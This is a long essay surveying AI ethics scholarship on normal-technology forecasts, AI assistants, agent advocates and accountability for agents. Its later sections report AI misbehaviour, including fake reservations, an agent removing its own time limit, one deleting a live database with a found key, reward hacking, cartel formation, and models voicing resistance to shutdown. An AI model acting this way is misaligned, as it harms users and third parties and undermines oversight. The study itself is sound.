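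The renaming came soon after the release of OpenAI's GPT-5, which disappointed many people and led some of them to read the essay. Narayanan and Kapoor told these new readers that they had probably misunderstood it. The thesis does not require AI to stop improving, so neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough would show whether it is right. They called its core "almost tautological", which leaves it unclear what would prove them wrong.

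In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with three people who had co-written *AI 2027*, titled *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). Nicholas Carlini brought the two sides together and wrote the first draft, after some of them had looked for strong disagreements about the near term at a workshop and found none. The five defined "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and cheaper, and agreed that AI would be a normal technology until then. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that if somebody built and deployed strong AGI within a decade, their view would have failed or stopped being useful.

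The statement lists eleven points of agreement. All five authors thought that AI would soon match experts on most existing benchmarks but might still be unable to book a flight reliably in 2029. They wanted independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, and no autonomous AI in charge of critical systems. They also thought that secret, rapid improvement in a company's AI would be dangerous, whatever it led to. Both sides were too cautious on one point. They expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but within a year it was settling open questions in mathematics.

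Narayanan and Kapoor's work with people who expect superintelligence was a new alliance, but neither side presented it as a change of view. They still disagree widely about safety. Alignment means training an AI system to pursue what people intend, while control means limiting what it can do even if the training failed. Narayanan and Kapoor had written in their guide that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". *AI 2027* argues that control will work for weak systems and fail for superhuman ones. The hack that OpenAI announced in August 2026 suggests that companies can struggle with control well before systems become superhuman.

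### Resilience instead of restriction

The argument from slow adoption does not cover deliberate misuse, because criminals don't need institutional approval to use AI. Kapoor and Narayanan conceded this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, their May 2026 reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Thompson had accepted their view of jobs but thought that AI's dangers could justify government limits on what companies release. Kapoor and Narayanan replied that the risk of misuse depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more, and that governments should invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

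They compared this with nonproliferation, which tries to keep dangerous models out of most people's hands. Nuclear nonproliferation was at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no such physical bottleneck, and they estimated that rivals and freely downloadable models trail the best systems by months. Restrictions would therefore delay the spread of dangerous models only briefly unless governments kept extending them, perhaps to licenses for every new model. If a cheaper way of training models then appeared, a society that had relied on restrictions would have no other defense.

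"AI as Normal Technology" uses computer security as its preferred precedent. Programs that search software for weaknesses have outperformed unaided people for years, and anybody can download them. Defenders used the same programs to find and fix weaknesses before attackers could exploit them, helped by better updates and rewards for people who reported flaws. The paper acknowledges that the change was painful, and that for a while fifteen-year-olds could take down major shopping sites. It proposes extending similar defensive help to schools, hospitals and power grids to address risks from AI. To guard against biological attacks, it proposes that suppliers screen orders for synthetic DNA and that governments track dangerous materials.

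Most of the biological proposals are meant to stop an attack before it starts, so "resilience" is an odd label for them. They may well be sensible, but they restrict laboratories and suppliers instead of AI companies. Computer security is also a less reassuring precedent here, because deaths in a pandemic can't be reversed the way a company restores its files after an attack. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that resilience also depends on legislatures, agencies and local institutions working together, which they think the American government does badly.

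### The exception for AI that improves itself

Recursive self-improvement means AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does better research. The authors have changed their wording on this more than on anything else. In 2025 O'Reilly, a technology publisher, quoted Narayanan as saying that the arrival of recursive self-improvement would not be "an exception to these patterns". In the guide that September, they kept this position in the main text but conceded in a footnote that the whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if somebody achieved self-improvement.

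By July 2026 Narayanan had made the qualification part of his main claim. He told the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul that the framework was correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement as his example. He did not announce a change of mind, but this looks like a small one, because he had previously denied that there would be an exception.

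He still doubted that self-improvement would lead automatically to superintelligence. Companies could use "self-improvement" to describe a system that tries thousands of small adjustments and keeps whatever works, which he called glorified search, or one that replaces the creativity of every AI researcher in the world. Even the second kind would not shorten the ten to fifteen years it can take to test a medical treatment on thousands of people. He concluded that nothing a company does in a laboratory will suddenly put everybody out of work.

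Narayanan's doubt was partly about AI's creativity. He said that AI was much better at tasks with checkable answers, and that language models seemed "nowhere close" to making the surprising connections behind great scientific discoveries. The proofs that AI produced in 2026 make the second claim harder to believe, at least about mathematics. But proofs are checkable, so they don't contradict his distinction between checkable and open-ended work.

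Narayanan also argued that people working with AI would stay ahead of AI working alone, because human intelligence has always consisted largely of learning and tools. He and Kapoor had predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting geopolitical events. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that counting the AI as part of the human team makes the general claim true by definition. In chess, teams of a person and a computer beat computers alone for some years, until the person had nothing left to add. Narayanan and Kapoor regard chess as a special case in which speed decides the outcome. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that AI also overtook people at predicting the shapes of proteins, where speed was not what held people back.

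Narayanan thinks a future in which AI owned and ran companies would be dystopian even if the AI were perfectly aligned, and he wants laws to prevent it. This shows how much the forecast depends on people taking his advice. The guide called the thesis "as much a prescription as a prediction". But a company that expects its competitors to hand decisions to AI may not wait for its own institutions to adapt.

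### STABL and the missing quadrant

In November 2026 the pair founded a nonprofit research group, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), with the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, set out four theses:

- Advanced AI is a transformative general-purpose technology that could benefit society broadly.
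- The speed of human and organizational change will limit the pace of transformation more than progress in AI's abilities will.
- Institutions are a source of stability in a turbulent period but need serious reform.
- Managing AI's risks takes many defenses, of which alignment is only one, and resilience, now the most neglected, must become central.

They place themselves on a two-by-two chart. The vertical axis shows whether people take AI's transformative potential seriously, and the horizontal axis whether they take the bottlenecks seriously. They illustrate three of the positions with medicine:

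| Position on the chart | AI's potential | Bottlenecks | View of new medicines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technological determinism (top left) | Taken seriously | Neglected | Superintelligence will rapidly cure nearly all diseases |
| Existing institutions as fixed points (bottom right) | Neglected | Taken seriously | Clinical trials take years, so faster drug discovery will not help much |
| STABL (top right) | Taken seriously | Taken seriously | Society should ask how to make testing faster and more efficient |

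The founders put many AI executives at the top left, alongside some of the industry's fiercest critics, who see slowing AI's progress as the main way to keep people safe. Gebru, Bender and Hanna fit the chart poorly. They resist adoption, as people at the bottom right do, but they want to change who holds power rather than defend existing institutions.

The theses repeat most of the 2025 essay, but recursive self-improvement, which STABL's founders barely discussed in 2025, now heads the lab's research agenda. They say they take it seriously because their model of progress differs from the one behind most forecasts, so they want to test the claims. In their first trials, agents attempted open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. The lab plans to repeat the tests as models improve, which would give its founders an early warning if their view were proving wrong.

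### Objections about power

In a talk on November 23, Audrey Watters, a writer on education technology, rejected the word "normal" for AI. She asked what had changed between "snake oil" and "normal", and suggested that AI still did not work as advertised but the public had grown used to the deception. She also connected the word to the old story that technology inevitably moves toward progress. Following the historian David Noble, she thinks this story protects engineers and their employers from political scrutiny.

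Watters acknowledged that her reading might be ungenerous, and in places it was. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly reject technological inevitability, and she interprets their word as "mundane", a meaning they had disowned a year earlier. But her question about power applies quite well to STABL, whose founders describe bans on AI legal advice and resistance to self-driving cars as obstacles to progress. A taxi driver might agree that the cars are safer and still ask who decided that his job was holding back progress.

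Henry Farrell, a political scientist, and Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, focus on such relationships in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (May 2026). They define a social technology as a systematic way of reorganizing relations among people, and give markets, bureaucracies and democracy as earlier examples. They argue that a language model connects its users with the people who wrote the texts in its training data, though the users seem to be dealing only with a machine. They think it is a category error to regard such models as early forms of self-motivated agents.

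Farrell and Shalizi also look to the Industrial Revolution and dismiss stories of superintelligence. But they call AI's consequences impossible to predict and want social scientists to map them as they happen, while Narayanan and Kapoor are willing to make forecasts that span decades. In studying the sepsis agent, Narayanan and Kapoor would ask what delays its use and which delays are worth removing. A researcher following Farrell and Shalizi might ask whose medical knowledge the agent passes on, and whether a nurse who disagrees with it can still get a doctor to listen.

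## Ethical analysis of AI assistants that act for users

Narayanan and Kapoor ask how fast people will adopt agents, while other scholars have asked whom the agents might wrong. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini et al., 2024) spends more than 200 pages on software that would book, buy and negotiate for people, which hardly anyone had at the time. Iason Gabriel, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, told Google Workspace that the paper took almost two years and began with the question of what would come after language models. He and his co-authors realized that developers could build agents on top of those models, and wondered what a society with a million or a billion agents would be like.

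They define an advanced AI assistant as a system that users talk to in ordinary language and whose function is to plan and act for users in line with users' expectations. An assistant booking a table for dinner may decide for itself to check its user's calendar or ask what food she likes, but it is not supposed to choose its own goals.

Because the definition is based on function, a system that emails the wrong person is still an assistant, though a faulty one, whereas a definition based on ability would exclude it. The functional definition also sets no moral requirements, so a manipulative system can still count as an assistant.

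### Four parties who can be wronged

Safety researchers had usually treated alignment as a relation between an AI system and the person or group whose intentions it should follow. Gabriel and colleagues describe it as a relation among the assistant, its user, its developer and society, which includes people who don't use the assistant. On this account, biased software in policing, health care and welfare is misaligned too. They thus use a term from safety research to ask the usual question of AI ethics, which is who is harmed by a system that benefits others.

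They list eight ways in which an assistant can be misaligned. Suppose that a man with a painful knee asks his assistant for the earliest possible appointment with a surgeon. His request is innocent, but other patients want the same appointments. Here is how each kind of misalignment might look in his case:

| Who gains | Who loses | What might happen |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant (its own goal) | The user | The assistant has learned to maximize completed bookings, so it talks him into a clinic he doesn't want |
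| The assistant (its own goal) | Society | To complete the booking, it persuades him to exaggerate his pain, and sicker patients wait longer |
| The user | Society | It reserves slots at ten clinics under false names and cancels nine too late for anyone else to use them |
| The developer | The user | It hides the nearest clinic because a different one pays the developer for referrals |
| The developer | Society | The developer persuades clinics to stop taking phone calls, so that patients need its product |
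| Society | The user | It refuses to search outside his district, to keep waiting lists even, though he has a right to go elsewhere |
| Nobody | The user | It cancels his existing appointment by mistake and can't find another |
| Nobody | Society | Thousands of assistants check the booking site so often that it crashes |

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh who co-wrote the paper, gave Hendrix (2024) a similar example in *Considering the Ethics of AI Assistants*. A user asks for a quiet restaurant for an anniversary dinner, and the assistant makes 50 fake reservations to keep the other tables empty. The user could not have forbidden this in advance because it would never have occurred to her.

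Gabriel and colleagues allow an assistant to favor its user to some degree, because one that didn't would be useless. They call an assistant misaligned if it favors one party disproportionately, or if it harms the user or society without benefiting anyone, and they want assistants to be "loyal but not too loyal". They think a society should use fair deliberation to decide how much favoritism is proportionate. Few societies have deliberated about this, and they acknowledge that developers often choose an assistant's principles in private.

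Their account is therefore more useful for identifying who has a claim than for settling the claims. Suppose the man's assistant uses no false names but checks for cancellations every ten seconds. If he phoned the clinic every morning himself, people would call him persistent. Under this account, the developer should consider the other patients, but it provides no rule for how often the assistant may check.

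It still improves on a popular standard for chatbots, that they should be "helpful, honest and harmless". Gabriel and colleagues consider that standard a good start but object that it doesn't properly address cases in which helping one person harms another. The man's assistant could help him and be honest with the clinic but leave a sicker patient waiting.

### Trust and dependence

A user cannot easily tell whether an assistant is hiding information from him, such as the location of the nearest clinic. Gabriel and colleagues distinguish competence trust, the belief that an assistant can do its job, from alignment trust, the belief that the assistant and its developer have the right motives and commitments toward the user. A warm, humanlike manner encourages alignment trust, but the user cannot learn from it who is paying the developer. In their example, a user thinks of his assistant as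 a friend who books holidays to suit his tastes, but it favors airlines and hotels that have paid for access to him.

Some philosophers object that people can rely on a machine but can't trust it, because it has no motives. Gabriel and colleagues keep the word "trust" but agree that the objection draws attention to the people behind the machine, who do have motives. They propose, in part, to make trust less necessary. They want developers to publish claims about their products precise enough for outsiders to check, and they want independent bodies to oversee developers.

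They also worry about people who come to depend on an assistant. Emotional dependence makes the assistant painful to give up and the user easier to manipulate. Material dependence makes it hard to manage without the assistant. For example, a visually impaired woman might decline a program that would help her get around the city because her assistant already guides her. If the developer then drops that feature, she has neither form of help. They argue that developers who let people depend on them in these ways take on duties of care, much as doctors and therapists do. At a minimum, developers should protect users from harm when shutting down a service.

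This had already happened with Replika, a companion chatbot. In early 2023 its maker, Luka, removed some features. Many users were devastated, and one compared the change to a lobotomy.

### Unequal access

Gabriel and colleagues describe three kinds of unequal access: some people have no assistant, others have one that works badly for them, and others can get only one that harms them. They cite research on voice assistants that often failed to understand speakers of African American Vernacular English. Some speakers changed how they talked to make the software work. This makes the fault harder for developers to detect, because they hear only the altered speech.

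The problem could get worse as assistants spread. A hospital whose patients mostly use assistants may decide it no longer needs anyone to answer the phone, which would leave people who would rather not use an assistant with no real choice. The authors also see reasons for hope, since software is cheap to copy, billionaires use the same search engines as everyone else, and less skilled workers may gain the most from AI's help.

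That hope is more plausible for some goods than for others. Everyone could learn more if everyone had an excellent tutor. But if every patient had an excellent AI assistant, a surgeon would still see the same number of people each week, and equal access would only stop some patients from jumping ahead of others.

### When many assistants interact

Problems can arise even if every assistant serves its user well. The paper gives the example of two friends, Rita and Robert, who ask their assistants to find somewhere to eat. Rita loves Japanese food and Robert prefers Italian. The assistants could compromise or take turns, but Rita's could also book a sushi restaurant a split second before Robert's responds and then treat the matter as settled.

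Game theorists illustrate this advantage with a contest in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws her steering wheel out the window wins, because the other driver must swerve. Developers who want their customers to prevail therefore have a reason to build assistants that commit first and refuse to back down. Robert may come to feel that Rita pushes him around, though neither knows the software is responsible. This matters little at dinner, but it would matter a great deal if the two were elected officials dividing a budget.

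Automated systems can also trigger harmful reactions in one another. On May 6, 2010, American stock indices lost about a trillion dollars within fifteen minutes, and many experts blamed trading algorithms that reacted to one another's sales. The fall ended when an automatic circuit breaker paused the market. Gabriel and colleagues want similar automatic safeguards for assistants, and possibly regulators who can order a company to withdraw a release. They point out that laboratory tests of an assistant can't show its effects on a whole society, so someone has to monitor those effects after its release.

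The authors also think assistants could cooperate where people currently fail to. With their users' permission, assistants could share travel plans to reduce traffic jams, or run household appliances when green electricity is plentiful.

### What the 2025 comment added

By 2025, companies were already selling agents for customer service. In *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (2025), a comment in Nature, Gabriel, Keeling and two colleagues at Google turned from possible harms toward rules and used examples closer to ordinary life. In one, an assistant switches its user to a better phone contract, cancels the old one, and pays the cancellation fee from the user's bank account. In another, a lawyer's AI assistant sends out a confidential brief for feedback without recognizing that only the lawyer's own team should see it.

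As the lawyer's case shows, an assistant must ask enough questions to avoid expensive mistakes, but not so many that it is not worth having. The authors suggest that agents should check with their users before high-stakes decisions and keep a log of what they do. They also cite a real ruling from February 2024, in which a tribunal held Air Canada to a discount on a bereavement fare that its chatbot had wrongly offered a customer.

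They propose as a starting point that an agent should not do anything that would be illegal for its user to do. The rule is clear, but it has gaps. They note that the law sometimes doesn't cover a situation, such as when an anxious user asks an assistant for something close to a diagnosis. Lawmakers have also often relied on human limits without noticing, so few legislatures have banned, for example, calling a clinic ten thousand times a day, which no person could do.

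Safety researchers typically worry that an agent will pursue its goal by forbidden means, and the comment also gives this worry more space than one might expect from ethicists. It describes an AI research assistant that tried to remove its time limit by rewriting the code. It recommends realistic tests in secure environments, randomized trials of how using an agent for months affects people, and agents that monitor other agents.

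### Agents that answer to users

Sayash Kapoor, the legal scholar Noam Kolt and the philosopher Seth Lazar (2025) concentrate on one of the eight kinds of misalignment, in which the developer gains at the user's expense. Their paper *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* argues that this is likely if the companies that dominate search, communication and shopping also control people's agents. They call such products "platform agents" and regard them as double agents, because users give the instructions but the company keeps ultimate control. They expect platform agents to bring more surveillance, less choice for users, and finely targeted manipulation of markets.

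*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* argues that people should have "agent advocates" instead of platform agents. Users would control these advocates, which would serve only their users' interests. This would require broad public access to computing power and capable models. It would also require engineers who can build such an agent and then resist the temptation to become the next platform.

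An advocate would probably show the man with the bad knee the nearest clinic. But it might not help the other patients, and could make things worse for them, since a perfectly loyal assistant has the strongest reason to reserve ten slots. Gabriel and colleagues wanted loyalty to have limits, which somebody has to set. A platform company could impose them on millions of agents at once, for good or bad reasons. If users control their own agents, the clinic or the law would have to set more of the limits.

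### Ethics written inside AI companies

Much of this research comes from people whose employers sell assistants. The 2024 paper has 57 authors, 52 of whom listed an affiliation with some part of Google, and the Nature comment's four authors all held posts there. The 2024 paper has also become a reference work, and the MIT AI Risk Repository's *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (February 2026) featured it as one of the repository's frameworks for classifying AI's risks.

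Gabriel's defense is that developers know things about a technology before anyone else does, and so have a responsibility to think about its consequences. That is a good reason for insiders to publish, but it doesn't show that they are free to publish everything. The paper does criticize the industry, warning that companies may profit from making users dependent and using the term "ethics washing" for talk of trustworthy AI that serves as cover. It also acknowledges that it relied mainly on experts and that involving the public would have revealed blind spots.

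Vallor, who is not a Google employee, was blunter in her interview with Hendrix. She said that commercial incentives in AI are "misaligned with the outcomes that we're seeking". She also said that there is no "we" choosing the future, because a few governments and companies hold most of the power to decide. She wanted the public to share that power as well as have a chance to comment.

Where the authors work seems to have affected the remedies they propose more than the problems they describe. Both groups describe a developer that exploits its own users. The Google authors mostly ask developers to behave better and regulators to check that they do, while Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, who are academics, would take control away from the developers. The 2024 paper also has much more on how to build assistants well than on whether to build them. According to *Beyond Intelligence*, from Stanford University's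 McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, some participants at a workshop the center ran with Google DeepMind asked whether anyone should be building such agents at all. The proposal that won wide agreement there was a registry to identify them.

### Whether to study what does not yet exist

All of this is anticipatory ethics, the moral analysis of a technology's likely effects before they have occurred. Lazar, who had co-written one of the replies to the 2023 extinction statement, published a defense of the practice in April 2025. Its critics make three main complaints:

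- It feeds hype, because an ethicist who studies powerful agents has to accept, at least for the sake of argument, what companies say about their products.
- It diverts attention from people whom AI is harming now.
- It rests on bad predictions, often because the forecaster infers a technology's effects from its design and ignores what people will do with it.

Lazar agrees that the record of prediction is poor. Writers once expected the internet to trap everyone in echo chambers and targeted advertising to turn people into puppets, but the truth was much more complicated. He therefore limits the subject to what he calls the technological horizon, meaning the possible worlds that people can understand reasonably well from what they know about current AI and institutions. Within that horizon, he argues, ethicists should ask which hazards and opportunities would arise if plausible extensions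 of today's systems gained a particular ability, rather than forecast how everything will turn out.

He thinks such work is most valuable when a technology is improving quickly, could reach the public soon after its invention, might turn out very well or very badly, and can still be influenced. He cites research on biased algorithms as a success, arguing that discrimination by machine learning has done less damage than the literature led people to fear because researchers warned about it early. That may be true, but it is hard to test, since if a harm never occurs, the warning may have worked or may have been mistaken. Some warnings also came too late or went unheeded, as in the case of the Dutch families whom the tax authority accused of fraud.

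Lazar dismisses the concern about hype too quickly. He argues that a claim about what would follow if agents became capable can't plausibly contribute to hype, but readers forget the condition. Gabriel and Manzini (2024) announced their paper on Google DeepMind's website by asking readers to imagine millions of assistants interacting on people's behalf. Less than a month later, Google's chief executive used the company's annual product event to promote agents, starting with shopping. Nothing suggests that Gabriel and Manzini meant to advertise, but they described the product's importance before Google had it to sell.

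His argument about attention is stronger. Whether concern for one problem reduces concern for another is an empirical question. Hoes and Gilardi found little sign of this effect in public opinion, but nobody has established whether it occurs in research budgets.

### How the horizon held up

In 2025 Lazar considered several futures for agents built on language models. They might stall for years because they were too unreliable, learn to do almost anything a competent person can do on a computer, or far surpass people. In early 2026 he wrote in *Coding Agents for Philosophers, New Journal, Weekly Updates*, a newsletter from his MINT lab at the Australian National University, that most of his recent work had assumed agents that could do a significant fraction of what people do with computers, and that this was "all now feasible".

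His assumption about abilities therefore held up well, but his view of how quickly agents would spread looks weaker. In 2025 he had argued that companies could send new models to billions of people in a software update, so powerful systems might arrive overnight in some areas. The newsletter acknowledges that agents had not yet transformed daily life "only because deployment and diffusion take time", which is what Narayanan and Kapoor had been saying.

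Some of the predicted hazards also appeared. The newsletter describes an agent that offered a change to matplotlib, free charting software. When the maintainers closed the proposal, the agent published a blog post accusing them of gatekeeping. The newsletter also mentions a simulated business test in which AI models used deception, fixed prices and formed cartels. An anecdote and a simulation can't show how common such behavior is, but both fit the worry that an agent will pursue its task at other people's expense.

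The horizon is less restrictive than it sounds, however. Lazar suspects that it includes even "transformative AI", which would rapidly change almost every part of society, because today's leading companies would probably build such AI with methods similar to their current ones. That part of his argument became more credible in 2026, when models from those companies settled open mathematical problems. But the horizon also depends on institutions staying roughly as they are, and transformative AI would by definition change them. Lazar acknowledges this difficulty and says that the subject may call for more ambitious social theory. Ethicists would then again risk making the bad predictions that the horizon was meant to prevent.

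The newsletter's main advice was for philosophers who write about AI to use coding agents themselves, because chatbots no longer show what AI can do. Lazar's own experiments often stalled in autumn 2025. Newer models then began to work, but they lost track of long tasks and coordinated poorly until a release in early 2026 largely solved both problems. His lab now uses agents to sort news, search a library of more than 1,500 papers and review drafts, and he invited outside scholars to try the tools at the lab's expense.

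This is nearly the opposite of Bender's call for firm resistance, and it is the better advice for judging agents' abilities. Someone who last tried a chatbot in 2023 would have a poor idea of what an agent could do in 2026. But using an agent mostly teaches a philosopher what it is like to be the user. To learn how agents affect other people, she would also have to talk to those who never asked for one, such as the matplotlib maintainers.

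## Holding people accountable for what AI agents do

AI ethics scholars have long asked who is accountable for a harmful decision that software helped to make. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, presented at the FAccT conference in Chicago in June 2023, Chan, Salganik and 20 colleagues asked the same question about systems that act with little supervision. Few companies then sold anything that people would now call an agent, so the paper relied on early examples such as AutoGPT, which ran GPT-4 in a loop.

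The group included Alan Chan and David Krueger, who signed FAccT's statement but were also concerned about extinction, and John Burden of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Chan's funders included Open Philanthropy and the Effective Ventures Foundation, both close to effective altruism, one of the movements that Gebru and Torres criticize. But the group wrote for an AI ethics audience and built on research by Gebru, Bender and Raji.

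### What makes a system more agentic

Chan and colleagues did not try to draw a line between agents and other software. They listed four characteristics and argued that a system becomes more agentic as it gains more of them, especially in combination:

- **Underspecification:** how far the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to reach it.
- **Directness of impact:** how far its actions affect the world without a person stepping in.
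- **Goal-directedness:** how far it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- **Long-term planning:** how far its design or training leads it to make decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions that reach far ahead.

Their example was a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, picks the papers, reads them and writes the summary. A more agentic system needs only the topic, and its user no longer decides which papers matter. They called a factory robot autonomous because it may run for hours without an operator, but not agentic because it affects only the product it is making.

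"Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems" (2023) uses the word "agency" to challenge the belief that developers fully control what their software does. A developer chooses a system's objective and training method, but the system may reach that objective in a way nobody expected, even if the code has no bugs.

### Why agency does not excuse people

Some critics call AI agency a myth that hides human decisions and badly paid human work. Chan and colleagues strongly agreed with these concerns but drew the opposite conclusion. They argued that people who think software can't have agency will not notice when they are handing their own decisions over to it. They compared developers and operators to employers, whom a court can hold liable for negligent hiring when an employee hurts someone, even though it was the employee who acted. They also wanted attention to the commercial pressure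 and company culture behind individual choices.

This position is compatible with Hanna's objection that whoever connects an agent to a hospital's records has made a decision. The remaining disagreement is about whether the vocabulary helps companies avoid blame, and it sometimes does. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, point out that engineers call a program "autonomous" when it runs without a prompt at each step, while philosophers following Kant use the word for a being that can give itself moral law. A company benefits from this confusion when it blames a failure on its system's "autonomous nature".

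Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, describes an April 2026 incident at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. A coding agent working in a test environment ran into a problem with its credentials, found a key to the company's cloud storage in an unrelated file, and used the key to delete the volume that held the live database. People could describe this as an agent going rogue or as someone leaving such a powerful key where an agent could read it. The second account identifies a decision that someone could have made differently. The first still matters because nobody told the agent to use that key, and its developers have to explain why it did.

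### The harms they predicted

Chan and colleagues expected many of the harms to be slow and spread thinly over many people. They cited evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm had contributed to higher rents across the United States. They also warned about recommendation systems trained to keep people engaged for months, because such a system can score better by changing what its users want.

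They also worried that institutions might hand decisions to AI systems a few at a time, each too small to alarm anybody, until people could no longer find out why, for example, their taxes had gone up. Meanwhile, the developers, executives and investors who control the systems would gain influence.

They also expected harms that nobody had identified yet, drawing on examples from safety research. A system trained to maximize its score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, had learned to keep circling to collect points instead of finishing the race. After further training, some language models had become more likely to say they did not want to be switched off. The researchers cautioned that expressing a goal is different from pursuing it.

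Chan and colleagues accepted that agents would fail, like the products Raji and her co-authors had studied, but thought that hype and investment would lead companies to deploy them anyway. PocketOS's experience bore out that prediction. Their warning about a gradual loss of collective control is much harder to test after three years. As a precaution, they suggested that governments could bar systems above a set threshold of agency from fields such as finance, health care or criminal justice.

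### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

Traceability is the ability to reconstruct which system did what, on whose instruction, and who answers for it. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, FAccT 2024) assesses three ways to improve it. The paper focuses on deployers, the companies that run agents and offer them to users, because all of an agent's inputs and outputs already pass through their systems.

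An agent identifier is a label on an agent's output that shows other parties that an agent is involved, and perhaps which one. When an agent contacts a website, the label could be a line in the request. It could also link to an "agent card" listing the underlying model, the agent's permissions, its test results and the people responsible for it.

Real-time monitoring means checking an agent's actions as they happen and stopping or pausing those that look wrong, much as a bank freezes a card when it suspects fraud. The deployer doesn't have to store anything to do this, but monitoring can catch only problems that are recognizable in the moment, such as a breach of a clear rule. It would miss a hiring agent whose bias shows up only across a thousand decisions.

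Activity logs record some of what an agent receives and produces so that investigators can examine it later. Developers can design software to document its own work automatically, as *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes, which gives it an advantage over human employees. More detailed logs are more useful, but they cost more and intrude further on users. Chan and colleagues therefore presented the measures as options for study and did not call for their immediate adoption.

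In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), a group that included several of the same researchers and Lazar, widened the list. They compared training an agent to behave well with teaching people to drive. Roads also need traffic lights and license plates, and they argued that agents will need external equivalents. One is identity binding, which links an agent to a verified person or company, without necessarily making the name public. Another is certification, in which somebody vouches for a claim about an agent, such as which tools it can use. They also proposed ways to report incidents and undo an agent's actions.

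Scholars acknowledged that certification can go wrong. A company called TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites, often without checking their policies, and one researcher found that sites with the seal were less trustworthy than sites without it. Progress has been uneven. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) described infrastructure for detecting and remedying harmful behavior as less mature.

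A record of events does not by itself divide the blame for them. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, argue that harm often comes from a combination of parts, each of which passed its own safety review. They want systems to produce provenance, a continuous record of how an outcome came about that shows what each party contributed. They define a party's causal contribution as a difference between two probabilities:

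*contribution = P(harm, given what happened) − P(harm, given the same events without that party's relevant decisions)*

On their account, a party bears responsibility if its contribution is above zero and it could reasonably have foreseen the harm. They judge foresight by what a well-informed company in that role should have known, so staying ignorant does not excuse a company. Any remaining responsibility falls on institutions that could have closed the gap but did not. They acknowledge that nobody can observe the second probability directly, but investigators can estimate it by replaying the events with one thing changed.

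### A wrongly filed benefits claim

To see what these measures add, suppose that Dana, a warehouse worker, loses her job in mid-March and asks her AI assistant to claim unemployment benefits. One company sells the assistant, another supplies the model behind it, and a third provides a payroll connector that looks up wages. The connector lists wages by the date the employer paid them, which is what tax software needs. Dana has not yet been paid for March, so the connector returns zero and the assistant tells the state that she earned nothing that month. The state overpays her, discovers the error six months later and accuses her of fraud.

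A review of the connector alone would find nothing wrong with it. Each measure would establish part of the story:

| Measure | What it would establish | What would stay unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | An agent filled in the form, and possibly which one | Where the wrong figure came from |
| Identity binding | The agent was acting for Dana | Whether Dana saw the figure |
| Certification | Somebody vouched for the connector's wage data | Whether anyone had tested it on benefits claims |
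| Real-time monitoring | Zero wages in a month with a job looked suspicious, if anyone had written a rule for that | Whether errors that looked more plausible got through |
| Activity logs | The agent requested March wages, received zero, and did or did not ask Dana to confirm | Whether Dana understood the question, and anything a company didn't record or won't release |
| Provenance | Roughly how much each company's choices raised the chance of the error | What each company should have foreseen, and what it owes Dana |

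Identity binding could even hurt Dana if it links the agent only to its user, because the state would have no name but hers. Officials in Michigan and the Netherlands also pursued the people who had claimed the money. Chan and colleagues suggest that an agent could also be bound to others who share responsibility for it, such as an insurer or a company that oversees it.

Getting the logs may be difficult too. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-day workshop in Valencia, where 30 experts noted that the person supervising an agent may see only the final result while another company holds the records that explain it. The European Union's AI Act assigns duties to providers, deployers, importers and distributors, but the parties in a chain like Dana's do not fit neatly into these roles.

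An example with invented numbers shows how the provenance formula would work. Suppose investigators replay Dana's claim 100 times and the agent files it wrongly 90 times. If they fix the connector so that it also shows when she earned the wages, the agent files it wrongly 5 times, so the connector company's contribution is 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. If they leave the connector alone but make the assistant ask Dana about her March wages, the agent files it wrongly 20 times, so the assistant company's contribution is 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70. The contributions add up to more than 1 because either change alone would have prevented most of the errors. If both companies could have foreseen the harm and institutions bear none of the blame, the connector company's share is about 55 percent and the assistant company's is about 45 percent.

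But if the connector company sold its product only for tax returns and had no reason to expect benefits claims, its share would fall to zero. Investigators couldn't tell from any replay whether that excuse is a good one. The formulas also don't determine how much responsibility belongs to institutions, such as a state agency that treats a mistake as fraud. Provenance would give a court better evidence, but the court would still have to make these judgments.

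If the companies reply that Dana should have checked the form, *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that this is enough. The researchers collected users' complaints from Reddit and asked 73 experienced users about the failures described. These users rated the most severe failures as the hardest to notice. The study recorded their opinions and didn't measure what people catch, but it suggests that a click on "approve" is weak evidence that a user accepted the consequences.

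### What developers disclose

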